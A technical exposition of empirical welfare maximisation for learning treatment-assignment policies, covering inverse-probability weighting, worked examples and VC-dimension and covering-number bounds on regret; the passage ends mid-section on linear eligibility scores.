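# Empirical Welfare Maximisation: How VC Dimension Bounds the Regret of Learned Treatment Policies

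## Choosing whom to treat from data

Empirical welfare maximisation (EWM) is a statistical method for deciding who should receive a treatment. The treatment can be a drug, a scholarship, a place on a job-training course, or anything else a decision-maker can give to some people and withhold from others. The method requires data on both treated and untreated people, and a fixed set of rules that the decision-maker would be willing to apply, such as "treat everyone with less than twelve years of schooling". It estimates the average outcome the population would have under each rule and selects the rule with the highest estimate.

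Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) named the method and gave its basic theory in *Who should be treated?*, which *Econometrica* published in 2018. They took up a problem that Manski (2004) had brought into econometrics in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*. A planner who has only a sample will sometimes treat the wrong people, and the problem is to determine how much welfare this can lose compared with knowing the truth.

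### Welfare, regret and the three assumptions

Every person has two potential outcomes: $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. Each person also has covariates $X$, which are characteristics fixed before treatment, such as age, schooling or past earnings. The indicator $D$ equals 1 for a person who received the treatment in the data and 0 for one who did not. The observed outcome is $Y = D\,Y(1) + (1-D)\,Y(0)$, and the other potential outcome is never observed. The sample is $n$ people drawn at random from the population that the decision-maker wants to treat.

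A policy $\pi$ assigns treatment from covariates alone: $\pi(x) = 1$ means that people with covariates $x$ get the treatment, and $\pi(x) = 0$ means that they do not. The policy class $\Pi$ is the set of policies allowed. The welfare of a policy is the population's average outcome under it,

$$W(\pi) = E\big[Y(1)\,\pi(X) + Y(0)\,(1-\pi(X))\big] = E[Y(0)] + E\big[\tau(X)\,\pi(X)\big],$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the average treatment effect, $Y(1) - Y(0)$, among people with covariates $x$. Since $E[Y(0)]$ is the same for every policy, comparing policies comes down to comparing the last term, the gain over treating nobody. The formula is less narrowly utilitarian than it looks. The decision-maker can subtract the cost of treatment from the outcome, or replace income by a concave function of income so that a pound counts for more in a poor household.

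With no limits on $\Pi$, the best policy would treat exactly those $x$ with $\tau(x) \ge 0$. This is the first-best policy, and a restricted class may not contain it. Let $W^*_\Pi$ be the highest welfare that any policy in $\Pi$ attains. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$W^*_\Pi - E\big[W(\hat\pi)\big],$$

with the expectation taken over the random samples that might have turned up. If the outcome is annual earnings in dollars, regret is in dollars per head. Two very different policies with the same welfare have the same regret, so nothing in the definition requires $\hat\pi$ to settle down on one particular rule. And because regret averages over samples, a bound on it is a guarantee about a procedure. As Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, points out in a review of this literature, it does not tell a policymaker how good the recommendation from the one sample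 actually drawn will be.

Kitagawa and Tetenov make three assumptions about the data. One is unconfoundedness, which means that treatment is independent of potential outcomes among people with the same covariates. A randomised experiment guarantees this. Researchers cannot test it in observational data, and it fails if, for example, caseworkers steer the most motivated applicants into training and motivation is not among the covariates.

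The regret guarantees also require all outcomes to lie in an interval of length $M$. EWM can be run without knowing $M$, which appears only in the guarantees, so this requirement causes little difficulty in practice.

The remaining condition is overlap. The propensity score $e(x)$ is the probability that a person with covariates $x$ received the treatment in the data, and overlap requires $\kappa \le e(x) \le 1-\kappa$ at every $x$, for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1/2. Overlap would fail if every applicant over sixty went into training, because the data would contain no untreated applicants over sixty. In an experiment, the designer sets $e(x)$ and so knows it exactly. The rest of this section assumes that $e(x)$ is known.

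### Estimating the welfare of a policy nobody has tried

The data come from whatever assignment happened to take place, and the aim is to estimate average outcomes under a different one. Inverse-probability weighting does this. Suppose that one person in four with covariates $x$ received the treatment. Each of them then stands in for four people, so multiply their outcomes by four, count everyone else as zero, and average. In symbols,

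$$E\!\left[\frac{YD}{e(X)}\,\Big|\,X=x\right] = \frac{E[Y(1)\,D \mid X=x]}{e(x)} = \frac{E[Y(1)\mid X=x]\;e(x)}{e(x)} = E[Y(1)\mid X=x].$$

The first step holds because $Y = Y(1)$ whenever $D = 1$. The second uses unconfoundedness, which lets the expectation of the product split into a product of expectations, and overlap keeps the denominator away from zero. The same argument with $1-D$ and $1-e(X)$ recovers the average of $Y(0)$. Subtracting one from the other gives each person a score,

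$$\Gamma_i = \begin{cases} Y_i/e(X_i) & \text{if person } i \text{ was treated,} \\ -\,Y_i/\big(1-e(X_i)\big) & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

whose average among people with covariates $x$ is $\tau(x)$. A single score is a wretched guide to the person it belongs to, since it rests on one outcome and ignores the one that never happened. Averages of many scores are another matter. The estimated welfare of a policy is

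$$\widehat W(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{Y_i(1-D_i)}{1-e(X_i)} + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Gamma_i\,\pi(X_i),$$

and EWM chooses the policy in $\Pi$ that makes it largest:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \widehat W(\pi).$$

The first sum does not involve $\pi$, so EWM amounts to adding up the scores of the people each policy would treat and choosing the policy with the largest total. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (2026) describes this as maximising welfare as if the sample were the whole population.

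### An example with six people

Suppose a fair coin flip determined who entered a training course, so $e(x) = 1/2$ for everyone, and let the outcome $Y$ be 1 for a person who later found a job and 0 otherwise. A treated person's score is then $2Y$ and an untreated person's is $-2Y$. There are six people, with one covariate, perhaps years of work experience, that runs from 1 to 6.

| $x$ | Treated? | Outcome | Score | Estimated gain from treating everyone at $x$ or above |
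|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | no | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | no | 1 | −2 | −1/3 |

Let $\Pi$ contain the rules "treat if $x$ is at least $t$", including one with $t$ above 6, which treats nobody. The best choice is $t = 3$, which treats the last four people. Their scores sum to 2, so the estimated gain is $2/6 = 1/3$, or one extra job for every three people in the population.

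Without the restriction, the rule with the highest estimated gain treats only $x = 3$ and $x = 5$. Its estimated gain is $4/6 = 2/3$, twice as high as before. That estimate is not credible, because the rule treats the two people who found jobs after being assigned to training by the coin flip and skips the two who found jobs after being assigned to no training.

To see how little this means, suppose that training does nothing, and that the four people with jobs would have found them anyway. Every policy then has a true gain of zero. But each of those four adds 2 to the unrestricted rule's total if the coin assigns them to training, and nothing otherwise, because the rule then leaves them out. Averaged over the coin flips, the total is 4 and the estimated gain is 2/3, all of it due to overfitting. The threshold rules also overfit. Averaged over the sixteen equally likely patterns of coin flips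 for those four people, the best threshold has an estimated gain of 19/48, or about 0.40.

The two classes behave differently as the sample grows. Suppose there are 600 people instead of six, all with different values of $x$, and two thirds again find work regardless of training. The unrestricted rule's average spurious gain is still 2/3, but the best threshold rule's falls to about 0.05.

If training has no effect, a spurious gain in the estimate harms no one. But suppose training raises everyone's chance of a job from 0.5 to 0.7, so that the right policy is to treat everyone. The unrestricted rule would still refuse training to everyone whom the coin flip left untrained but who found work anyway, about a quarter of the sample. It also gives no guidance for people whose $x$ does not occur in the sample, because treating them or not leaves the estimate unchanged.

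Even the coding of the outcome can matter. Recording a job as 2 and no job as 1 changes nothing of substance, and in this sample the best threshold remains 3, with the same estimated gain. But the unrestricted rule now treats $x = 1$, 3 and 5, exactly the people the coin had picked for treatment, and its estimated gain rises to 5/3, although no policy could raise the average outcome by more than 1. The best threshold stayed the same partly by luck. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that adding a constant to all outcomes can change which policy EWM picks in a finite sample, and they suggest subtracting the sample mean from every outcome first.

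### Why the policy class needs limits

Many decision-makers face non-statistical limits on the policies they can choose. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan, 2016) gives the example of a school that awards scholarships only by a grade cut-off. The lecture slides *Treatment choice with many covariate values* (Tetenov, 2017) add that people subject to a public rule need to be able to understand it, and that a programme open to the rich but closed to the poor may be unacceptable whatever the estimates. The six-person example points to another reason to limit the choice of policies, which would apply even to a planner without these constraints.

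Manski's conditional empirical success rules are a simple form of EWM. They divide the population into a finite number of cells, for instance by sex and age group, and assign each cell the treatment that had the better average outcome in the experiment. The class $\Pi$ consists of every policy that treats some collection of whole cells, and the propensity score is the share of each cell that actually received the treatment. With that share in the denominator, the scores in a cell add up to the number of people in it times the difference between its treated and untreated averages, so EWM treats a cell exactly when its treated members did better on average.

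Manski also bounded the regret of these rules at their worst. In the version Opocher gives, take $K$ cells of equal size, each with half its members treated, and suppose the planner uses every covariate there is to define them. The bound then simplifies to

$$e^{-1/2}\,M\sqrt{K/n} \approx 0.61\,M\sqrt{K/n}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, not a propensity score. With 1,000 people, regret is at most 6% of the outcome range for 10 cells and 19% for 100 cells. Finer cells let the policy follow differences between people more closely, but each comparison uses fewer people, and once there are about as many cells as people, the bound is too loose to be useful.

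A continuous covariate, such as income measured to the penny, is the extreme case, since no two people share a cell. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, studied this case without restricting the policies or how outcomes vary with covariates. A method's worst-case regret is its regret in the population where that regret is highest, and minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any method can achieve. Stoye showed that minimax regret does not fall as the sample grows, and that a planner who wants to minimise worst-case regret can do no better than to flip a coin for each person and ignore the data.

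Suppose the effect at each $x$ is either $+M$ or $-M$, with no connection between one value of $x$ and the next. A new person almost surely has an $x$ that the sample lacks, and observations at other values don't reveal the sign of the effect there. Any method therefore gets half of these signs wrong on average and loses $M$ each time, for a regret of $M/2$. In any population, a coin flip loses on average half the size of the effect at each $x$, which is never more than $M/2$. So no method beats the coin flip by this standard, whatever the sample size. But it is plainly a bad way to choose treatments because, as Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan observe, it fails to approach the right policy even when the population stays fixed and the sample grows without limit.

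Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, called this result "pathological" and did not take it as advice to ignore data. The paper considers a cap on how much a covariate can shift outcomes. With such a cap, data on people with one covariate value are informative about people with other values, and pooling the data can be optimal.

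Kitagawa and Tetenov add no restrictions on the population. They restrict $\Pi$ and measure regret against the best policy in $\Pi$ rather than the first-best policy. The earlier population, with unconnected effects of $+M$ and $-M$, half of each, shows why both changes are needed. Suppose $\Pi$ is the set of threshold rules. The first-best policy gains $M/2$ per head by treating only those who benefit, while every threshold rule gains roughly nothing because any group it treats is an even mixture of people helped and people harmed. Regret against the first-best policy would therefore stay near $M/2$ however large the sample, but regret against the best threshold rule is close to zero, since that rule does no better than the others.

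One could object that this makes low regret easier to achieve, because the learned rule is compared only with the best rule in $\Pi$. Tetenov replies that a benchmark which allows arbitrarily complicated rules was never reasonable for public policy. That seems right where law or administration fixes $\Pi$. It is less convincing when an analyst picks $\Pi$ for convenience, because regret measured inside the class leaves out any welfare lost by making the class too small.

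### Thresholding an estimated effect

A more familiar approach, called a plug-in rule, is to estimate $\tau(x)$ first, usually by regression, and then treat everyone whose estimated effect is positive. This is easy to compute and gives a good policy if the estimate of $\tau$ is good, but the policy can be poor if the regression has the wrong functional form.

Suppose a covariate takes the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often, with true treatment effects of −1, −1 and 5. The best policy treats only $x = 3$, for an average gain of 5/3 per person. A plug-in rule could fit one straight line to the outcomes of the treated and another to those of the untreated in a randomised experiment, then treat wherever the difference between the lines is positive. Even with unlimited data, this rule chooses the wrong policy. The difference converges to the least-squares line through the true effects, which takes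 the values −2, 1 and 4, so the rule also treats $x = 2$ and gains only 4/3. Both policies are threshold rules, so a different line would have given the better one. But least squares minimises the squared distance to the effects rather than errors in their signs, and the large effect at $x = 3$ pulls the line above zero at $x = 2$. EWM over threshold rules compares the two policies by their estimated welfare and, with enough data, picks the better one.

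Kitagawa and Tetenov make the point more generally, for rules that treat people whose linear eligibility score exceeds a cut-off. If the regressions are misspecified, the plug-in rule's welfare may not approach the best in the class, but EWM's always does. The advice has since become standard, and *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on selecting subgroups, calls it an important insight of the policy-learning literature.

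A flexible regression does not fix the shape of $\tau$ in advance, but it has to assume that $\tau$ is smooth, and the resulting policy may be too irregular to put into practice. EWM needs to estimate only the average of $\tau(X)\pi(X)$ for each policy in the class, which is much easier than estimating $\tau(x)$ at every point. Athey and Wager (2018) point out in *Efficient Policy Learning* that an analyst can therefore get close to the best policy in the class even with a poor model of how the effect varies from person to person.

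Plug-in rules are not always worse than EWM. Athey and Wager cite work by Hirano and Porter showing that, when the effect function can be learned at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ and the policy class is unrestricted, thresholding an efficient estimate is optimal in large samples. Kitagawa and Tetenov note in a footnote that if the first-best policy lies outside $\Pi$, a flexible plug-in rule that can also leave $\Pi$ may eventually beat every policy in it. The case for EWM is strongest when the policy must belong to $\Pi$ and analysts don't trust the regression.

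### Treatment choice as classification

Sorting people into "treat" and "do not treat" looks like classification, the standard machine-learning task of predicting which of two groups a case belongs to. The likeness is exact in one respect. Label each person by the sign of their score, "treat" if positive and "do not treat" if negative, and let the size of the score be the weight of a mistake. Then for any policy

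$$\sum_i \Gamma_i\,\pi(X_i) = \sum_{i:\,\Gamma_i>0}\Gamma_i \;-\; \sum_{i:\,\pi(X_i)\neq \text{label}_i}|\Gamma_i|.$$

The first sum on the right is the same for all policies, so maximising estimated welfare is equivalent to minimising weighted classification error. Among the six people, the rule with $t = 3$ makes one mistake, at $x = 6$, with weight 2, so its total is $4 - 2 = 2$, as found earlier. Athey and Wager note that software for weighted classification can therefore search for the EWM policy. Their guarantees hold only if the software finds the true maximum, which can be computationally hard. Faster methods such as support vector machines replace the objective with a smoother one, and Tetenov regards them as poorly suited to problems with a restricted class of policies.

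Treatment choice differs from ordinary classification in its labels. In ordinary classification, someone has checked the training examples, for instance that a photograph labelled "cat" shows a cat. Here the label "treat" on the person at $x = 3$ means only that this person had the treatment and found a job. They might have found one anyway, so the correct label depends on what would have happened without the treatment, which no one can observe. Outcomes can also take any value in a range instead of just two values, and public policy often imposes constraints that are rare in classification, such as a limited number of places.

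In *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (2008), Beygelzimer and Langford reduced the problem to binary classification in a different way. Their method treats a low observed reward much as if the person had received the other option and done well. With $k$ options, the resulting policy's regret is at most $k-1$ times the classifier's regret. They also proved that no reduction of this kind can guarantee a smaller factor, and took the dependence on $k$ as a sign that learning from partly hidden outcomes is inherently different from learning with full labels.

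Still, the problem resembles classification closely enough that the theory of classification carries over with some changes, and Kitagawa and Tetenov used it to derive their main result. Suppose $\Pi$ has finite VC dimension $v$, meaning that $v$ is the largest number of points its policies can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. Then, in every population that meets the three assumptions, the expected welfare of the EWM policy falls short of that of the best policy in $\Pi$ by at most a universal constant times $(M/\kappa)\sqrt{v/n}$. No other method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{v/n}$ in the worst case.

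## VC dimension and VC-subgraph classes

In the six-person example, the unrestricted rule overfitted because it could treat any of the $2^6 = 64$ subsets of the sample, including the one that best matched the coin flips. The threshold rules could treat only seven of those subsets: nobody, the person with the highest $x$, the two people with the highest $x$, and so on up to everyone. VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, summarises this difference in flexibility in one number. It depends only on the policy class, so an analyst can work it out before collecting data.

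### Shattering

A policy class $\Pi$ shatters a finite set of points in the covariate space if, for every subset of those points, including the empty set and the whole set, some policy in $\Pi$ treats the points in the subset and none of the others. The VC dimension $v$ of $\Pi$ is the size of the largest set that $\Pi$ shatters, and it is infinite if $\Pi$ shatters sets of every size.

The threshold rules "treat if $x$ is at least $c$" have $v = 1$. They shatter any single point, because a low cut-off treats it and a high one does not. But they shatter no pair $x_1 < x_2$, because no rule treats $x_1$ without also treating $x_2$. Any class whose treated sets are nested one inside another also fails to shatter a pair, because treating each of two points alone requires two sets, neither of which contains the other.

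Now let $\Pi$ consist of the interval rules "treat if $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$", such as a course open only to people aged 25 to 40. An interval can cover both points of a pair, either one alone, or neither, so these rules shatter every pair. They cannot shatter three points, because any interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so $v = 2$.

Finding one pair that the rules shatter was enough to show that $v$ is at least 2. Showing that $v$ is at most 2 required ruling out every triple, which is usually the harder step for more complicated classes.

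If $\Pi$ shatters the covariate values in the sample, EWM can treat exactly the people with positive scores, and it overfits as badly as the unrestricted rule. $\Pi$ cannot shatter the covariate values of more than $v$ people.

Textbooks define "VC index" differently. Gu (2021), in *Vapnik-Červonenkis (VC) Classes and Uniform Entropy*, defines it as the smallest $n$ for which the class shatters no set of $n$ points. This gives 2 for thresholds and 3 for intervals, one more than the VC dimension in each case. Han (2018), in *Uniform Entropy*, uses "VC index" as another name for the VC dimension. The safest way to tell which definition a source uses is to check the value it gives for thresholds on a line.

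### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

A finite VC dimension looks like a weak restriction. It says only that among any $v+1$ points there is at least one subset that no policy picks out. One might expect a class on 100 points to satisfy this and still pick out a good share of all $2^{100}$ subsets. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, shortly after Vapnik and Chervonenkis had published the same result. If $\Pi$ has VC dimension $v \ge 1$, then from any $n \ge v$ points it picks out at most

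$$\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom{n}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{en}{v}\right)^{v}$$

subsets, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms. With $v$ fixed, the count grows like a power of $n$, not exponentially.

| Points $n$ | Subsets picked out by thresholds | Subsets picked out by intervals | $(en/v)^v$ for $v = 2$ | All subsets, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 66.5 | 64 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,051 | 18,473 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |
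| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | 1,847,264 | $1.1 \times 10^{301}$ |

With six points, the simplified bound exceeds the number of subsets, so it is uninformative. With 1,000 points, it is far smaller than the number of subsets. Intervals pick out exactly as many subsets as the binomial sum allows, so that part of the lemma cannot be improved. The regret proofs use the logarithm of such counts. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $v = 2$, the logarithm of the simplified bound is about 14, compared with 693 for the number of all subsets.

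Han proves the lemma by proving a stronger result, that a class picks out at most as many subsets as it shatters, counting the empty set as shattered. Han writes each picked-out subset as a row of zeros and ones, with a column for each point and a 1 where the policy treats. Han then takes one column and changes each 1 to 0 unless the resulting row is already in the table, and repeats this with the other columns until nothing changes. The process must end because every change removes a 1.

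For threshold rules on three points, the table starts with the rows 000, 001, 011 and 111. Nothing changes in the first column, because 111 would become 011, which is already in the table. In the second column, 111 becomes 101. In the third, 011 becomes 010 and 101 becomes 100. The final rows are 000, 001, 010 and 100, which are all the rows with at most one 1.

The general argument works the same way. Rows never merge, so their number stays the same. A change in column $i$ also never creates a newly shattered set $B$. If $i$ is not in $B$, the columns of $B$ do not change. If $i$ is in $B$ and the table shatters $B$ after the change, then every pattern on $B$ with a 1 in column $i$ appears in some row. That row kept its 1 only because the matching row with a 0 was already in the table, so both patterns were there before the change and the table already shattered $B$.

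Once the process has stopped, changing any 1 in a row to a 0 gives another row of the table. If a row has 1s at the points of $B$, the table therefore contains a row for every subset of $B$, so it shatters $B$. The table shatters no set of more than $v$ points, so no row has more than $v$ ones. The number of possible rows with at most $v$ ones is the binomial sum.

The second inequality takes one line of algebra, which appears in lecture notes from Washington University in St. Louis. Since $v/n \le 1$,

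$$\left(\frac vn\right)^{v}\sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom ni \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{v}\binom ni\left(\frac vn\right)^{i} \;\le\; \left(1+\frac vn\right)^{n} \;\le\; e^{v}.$$

### From sets to functions

Everything so far concerns which people a policy treats. That would be enough if the only question were how well the share of the sample that a policy treats matches the share of the population. But welfare averages outcomes, which can be any real numbers in a range, and divides them by propensity scores. Write $z = (y, d, x)$ for one person's outcome, treatment status and covariates, and let

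$$f_\pi(z) = \frac{y\,d}{e(x)}\,\pi(x) + \frac{y\,(1-d)}{1-e(x)}\,\big(1-\pi(x)\big).$$

The estimated welfare $\widehat W(\pi)$ is the average of $f_\pi$ over the sample, and the true welfare $W(\pi)$ is its average over the population. EWM can choose a poor policy when these two averages are far apart for some policy in $\Pi$. Bounding the gap for all policies at once requires a measure of the complexity of the class of functions $f_\pi$.

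The standard approach turns functions back into sets. The subgraph of a function $f$ is the region between its graph and zero,

$$SG(f) = \{(z,t) : 0 \le t \le f(z) \ \text{ or } \ f(z) \le t \le 0\}.$$

Each point of the subgraph consists of an observation $z$ and a height $t$. A class of functions is VC-subgraph if its subgraphs form a class of sets with finite VC dimension, and that dimension measures the complexity of the function class. Many authors, including Han and Gu, instead define the subgraph as the whole region below the graph. This swaps inside and outside for points with negative heights, but the swap does not affect whether a class shatters a fixed set of points, so both definitions give the same dimension.

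A class of functions shatters $k$ observations, each paired with its own height, if functions in the class pass above and below those heights in every combination. The class has dimension at least $k$ if it shatters some such set of $k$ observations. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that this quantity is also called the pseudo-dimension. For functions that take only the values 0 and 1, it equals the ordinary VC dimension.

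A class of functions that take infinitely many values can still have a low VC dimension. Gu's example is a rising curve $\psi(x - h)$ that shifts left or right as $h$ varies. The regions below these curves are nested, so they cannot shatter any pair of points, and the VC dimension is 1, the same as for threshold rules.

Baraud, in *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of an empirical process*, describes VC-major classes, for which the sets of $x$ where a function exceeds a given level have finite VC dimension. A VC-major class need not be VC-subgraph. For example, the class of all non-decreasing functions on a line is VC-major because its level sets are half-lines, which have VC dimension 1, but its subgraphs shatter sets of every size. Given any number of points, each higher and further right than the last, a non-decreasing function can pass just above or just below each one as required.

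### The transfer lemma

Kitagawa and Tetenov prove in their supplement that the class of functions $f_\pi$ has VC dimension no higher than that of the policy class. This holds even though the functions look much more complicated than the policies, since outcomes may vary continuously and the propensity score may be an irregular function of fifty covariates.

Let $\Pi$ have VC dimension $v$, and let $g$ and $h$ be any two fixed real-valued functions of $z$. For each policy, define a function that equals $g$ where the policy treats and $h$ where it does not:

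$$f_\pi(z) = g(z)\,\pi(x) + h(z)\,\big(1-\pi(x)\big).$$

The lemma says that these functions form a VC-subgraph class of dimension at most $v$.

To prove it, we take any $v+1$ points $(z_1,t_1),\dots,(z_{v+1},t_{v+1})$ and find a subset of them that no subgraph $SG(f_\pi)$ picks out. If $\pi$ treats $x_i$, then $f_\pi(z_i) = g(z_i)$, so the $i$-th point lies in $SG(f_\pi)$ exactly when it lies in $SG(g)$. If $\pi$ does not treat $x_i$, the same holds with $h$ in place of $g$. There are three cases.

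If some point lies in both $SG(g)$ and $SG(h)$, then it lies in $SG(f_\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, so no subgraph picks out the empty subset.

Suppose instead that some point lies in neither. Then it lies outside $SG(f_\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$, so no subgraph picks out all $v+1$ points.

In the remaining case, every point lies in exactly one of the two subgraphs. Call a point "$g$-only" if it lies in $SG(g)$ and "$h$-only" if it lies in $SG(h)$. A $g$-only point is in $SG(f_\pi)$ exactly when $\pi$ treats its $x_i$, and an $h$-only point exactly when $\pi$ does not. Since $\Pi$ shatters no set of $v+1$ points, there is a pattern of treatments $b_1,\dots,b_{v+1}$, each 0 or 1, that no policy in $\Pi$ produces at $x_1,\dots,x_{v+1}$. (If two of the points have the same $x$, any pattern that treats one and not the other will do.) Now consider the subset made up of

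- the $g$-only points with $b_i = 1$, and
- the $h$-only points with $b_i = 0$.

For $SG(f_\pi)$ to pick out exactly this subset, $\pi$ would have to treat the $x_i$ with $b_i = 1$ and no others. No policy in $\Pi$ does that, so no subgraph picks out the subset, which proves the lemma. The supplement interchanges the two kinds of point at one step, but this slip does not affect the lemma.

The six-person example illustrates the last case. The people at $x = 3$ and $x = 6$ both found jobs, but only the person at $x = 3$ was treated. With $e(x) = 1/2$, the first contributes 2 to a policy's total if the policy treats $x = 3$, the second contributes 2 if the policy leaves $x = 6$ untreated, and each contributes 0 otherwise. If both heights are 1, the point at $x = 3$ is $g$-only and the point at $x = 6$ is $h$-only. To pick out both, a policy must treat $x = 3$ but not $x = 6$, which no threshold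 rule does. The functions $f_\pi$ fail to shatter this pair because the threshold rules fail to shatter $\{3, 6\}$.

For EWM, set $g(z) = yd/e(x)$ and $h(z) = y(1-d)/(1-e(x))$. Outcomes and weights enter only through $g$ and $h$, which are the same for every policy, so they add no complexity. The policy only chooses between these two values for each person. Outcomes and weights do affect the size of the functions. The probabilities in the denominators are at least $\kappa$, and outcomes are at most $M/2$ in absolute value if their range is centred at zero, so the class has the constant envelope $M/(2\kappa)$. In the regret bound, $v$ comes from the policy class and $M/\kappa$ from the data.

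General rules for combining classes of functions give a weaker bound than the transfer lemma. Since $f_\pi = h + (g-h)\pi$, the class can be built from the policy class by multiplying by one fixed function and adding another. Adding a fixed function leaves the dimension unchanged, but Gu's rule for multiplying by one, converted from index to dimension, gives a bound of only $2v$. The transfer lemma gives $v$ because $\pi$ takes only the values 0 and 1. *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints* (2021) uses a version of the lemma with a single fixed function for policies that assign treatment in several stages.

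The lemma requires $g$ and $h$ to be fixed in advance. If an analyst estimates the propensity score from the same sample, $g$ and $h$ depend on the data, and the regret proof needs further steps.

### Covering numbers

The Sauer–Shelah count treats two policies as different even if they disagree about only one person in a million. Such policies have almost the same estimated welfare, so there is little need to control their errors separately. A covering number avoids this redundancy by counting policies only up to a chosen resolution.

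The Hamming distance between two policies is the share of the $n$ points on which they disagree. The covering number at radius $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of balls of that radius that together contain every policy in the class. For threshold rules and a radius of 0.1, five balls are enough, centred on the rules that treat 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the points. Five are still enough with a million distinct points, even though threshold rules can then produce a million and one different treatment assignments.

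David Haussler proved that something similar holds for every class of finite VC dimension. If every two policies in a collection from $\Pi$ disagree on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the points, the collection has at most

$$e\,(v+1)\left(\frac{2e}{\varepsilon}\right)^{v}$$

members. Such a collection is called a packing. A packing that has no room for another policy is also a cover, because every policy outside it must be within $\varepsilon$ of one of its members. The bound therefore applies to covering numbers too. With $v = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 24,100 for any number of points. Intervals pick out 500,501 subsets of a thousand points and about 500 billion subsets of a million.

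In *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017), Athey and Wager base their regret analysis on a bound of this type. They note that a class has finite VC dimension if and only if the logarithm of its covering number is at most a constant times $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, whatever the points. One direction follows from Haussler's result. For the converse, if $\Pi$ has infinite VC dimension, it shatters some set of $d$ points for every $d$. Any two of the $2^d$ resulting patterns differ on at least a share $1/d$ of the points, so a cover of radius just below $1/d$ needs all $2^d$ patterns. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows in proportion to $d$, which eventually exceeds any constant times $\log d$. Athey and Wager add that bounding the covering number directly is sometimes easier than finding the VC dimension first.

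For real-valued functions, the usual distance is the root mean square difference over the sample. Kitagawa and Tetenov take their bound from Theorem 2.6.7 of van der Vaart and Wellner's 1996 textbook, *Weak Convergence and Empirical Processes*. For a VC-subgraph class of dimension $v$ with constant envelope $\bar F$, the covering number at radius $\varepsilon\bar F$, for $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, is at most

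$$K\,(v+1)\,(16e)^{v+1}\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{2v},$$

where $K$ is a universal constant. The textbook states the theorem in terms of the VC index, which is why $v+1$ appears. The exponent is $2v$ instead of $v$ because of the change of distance. For functions with values 0 and 1, the mean square difference is the share of points on which they disagree, so a root mean square distance of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a Hamming distance of $\varepsilon^2$.

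MIT OpenCourseWare's *Covering numbers of the VC subgraph classes* gives a short proof of a slightly weaker bound. Suppose that a class of functions with values between −1 and 1 contains $m$ functions, and that every two of them differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on average over the sample, in absolute value. Choose $k$ random points $(z,t)$, with $z$ drawn from the sample and $t$ drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A random point lies in one function's subgraph but not the other's when $t$ falls between their values at $z$. Since $t$ ranges over an interval of length 2, this happens with probability greater than $\varepsilon/2$. The chance that two given subgraphs agree on all $k$ points is therefore at most

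$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{k} \le e^{-k\varepsilon/2}.$$

There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs of functions. If $k$ is at least $(4/\varepsilon)\log m$, the chance that any pair agrees on all the points is below one half. So there must be some choice of $k$ points from which the $m$ subgraphs pick out $m$ different subsets. But the Sauer–Shelah lemma allows at most $(ek/v)^v$ subsets when $k \ge v$, which gives roughly

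$$m \le \left(\frac{4e}{v\,\varepsilon}\,\log m\right)^{v}.$$

The left side grows much faster in $m$ than the right, so $m$ cannot be large. Solving the inequality gives at most $\big(\tfrac{8e}{\varepsilon}\log\tfrac7\varepsilon\big)^v$ functions. This bound does not depend on the sample size, because we apply the lemma to the $k$ random points rather than the $n$ people.

Haussler's sharper argument removes the factor $\log(7/\varepsilon)$. For EWM this improves the constant but not the rate, because a logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ affects only the constant under chaining, the technique that turns covering numbers into regret bounds. A logarithm of $n$ does worsen the rate. It appears when the Sauer–Shelah count is applied directly to the sample and each distinct policy is controlled separately, which gives a regret bound of order $\sqrt{v\log(n/v)/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{v/n}$. With $v =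 5$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the extra factor makes the bound about 2.3 times as large, before constants. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) has a factor of this kind in its worst-case guarantee for a method that can decline to choose a treatment.

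## Which policy classes have finite VC dimension

Cut-offs, points scores, short checklists and most other rules that public programmes use have a small VC dimension, often equal to the number of adjustable coefficients. Neural networks are an exception, and some classes that look restrictive have infinite VC dimension.

If the covariates take only finitely many values, every policy class has finite VC dimension. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that $v$ cannot exceed the number of possible values, since there are no further points to shatter. A planner who sees only an applicant's sex and which of twelve levels of schooling they completed can distinguish at most 24 kinds of people, so $v \le 24$ even with no restriction on the policy. Manski's rules, which may treat any subset of $K$ covariate cells, have $v = K$. With continuous covariates, whether the dimension is finite depends on the class.

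### Eligibility scores

A linear eligibility score is a weighted sum of covariates, and the policy treats everyone whose score is high enough:

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \dots + \beta_dx_d \ge 0.$$

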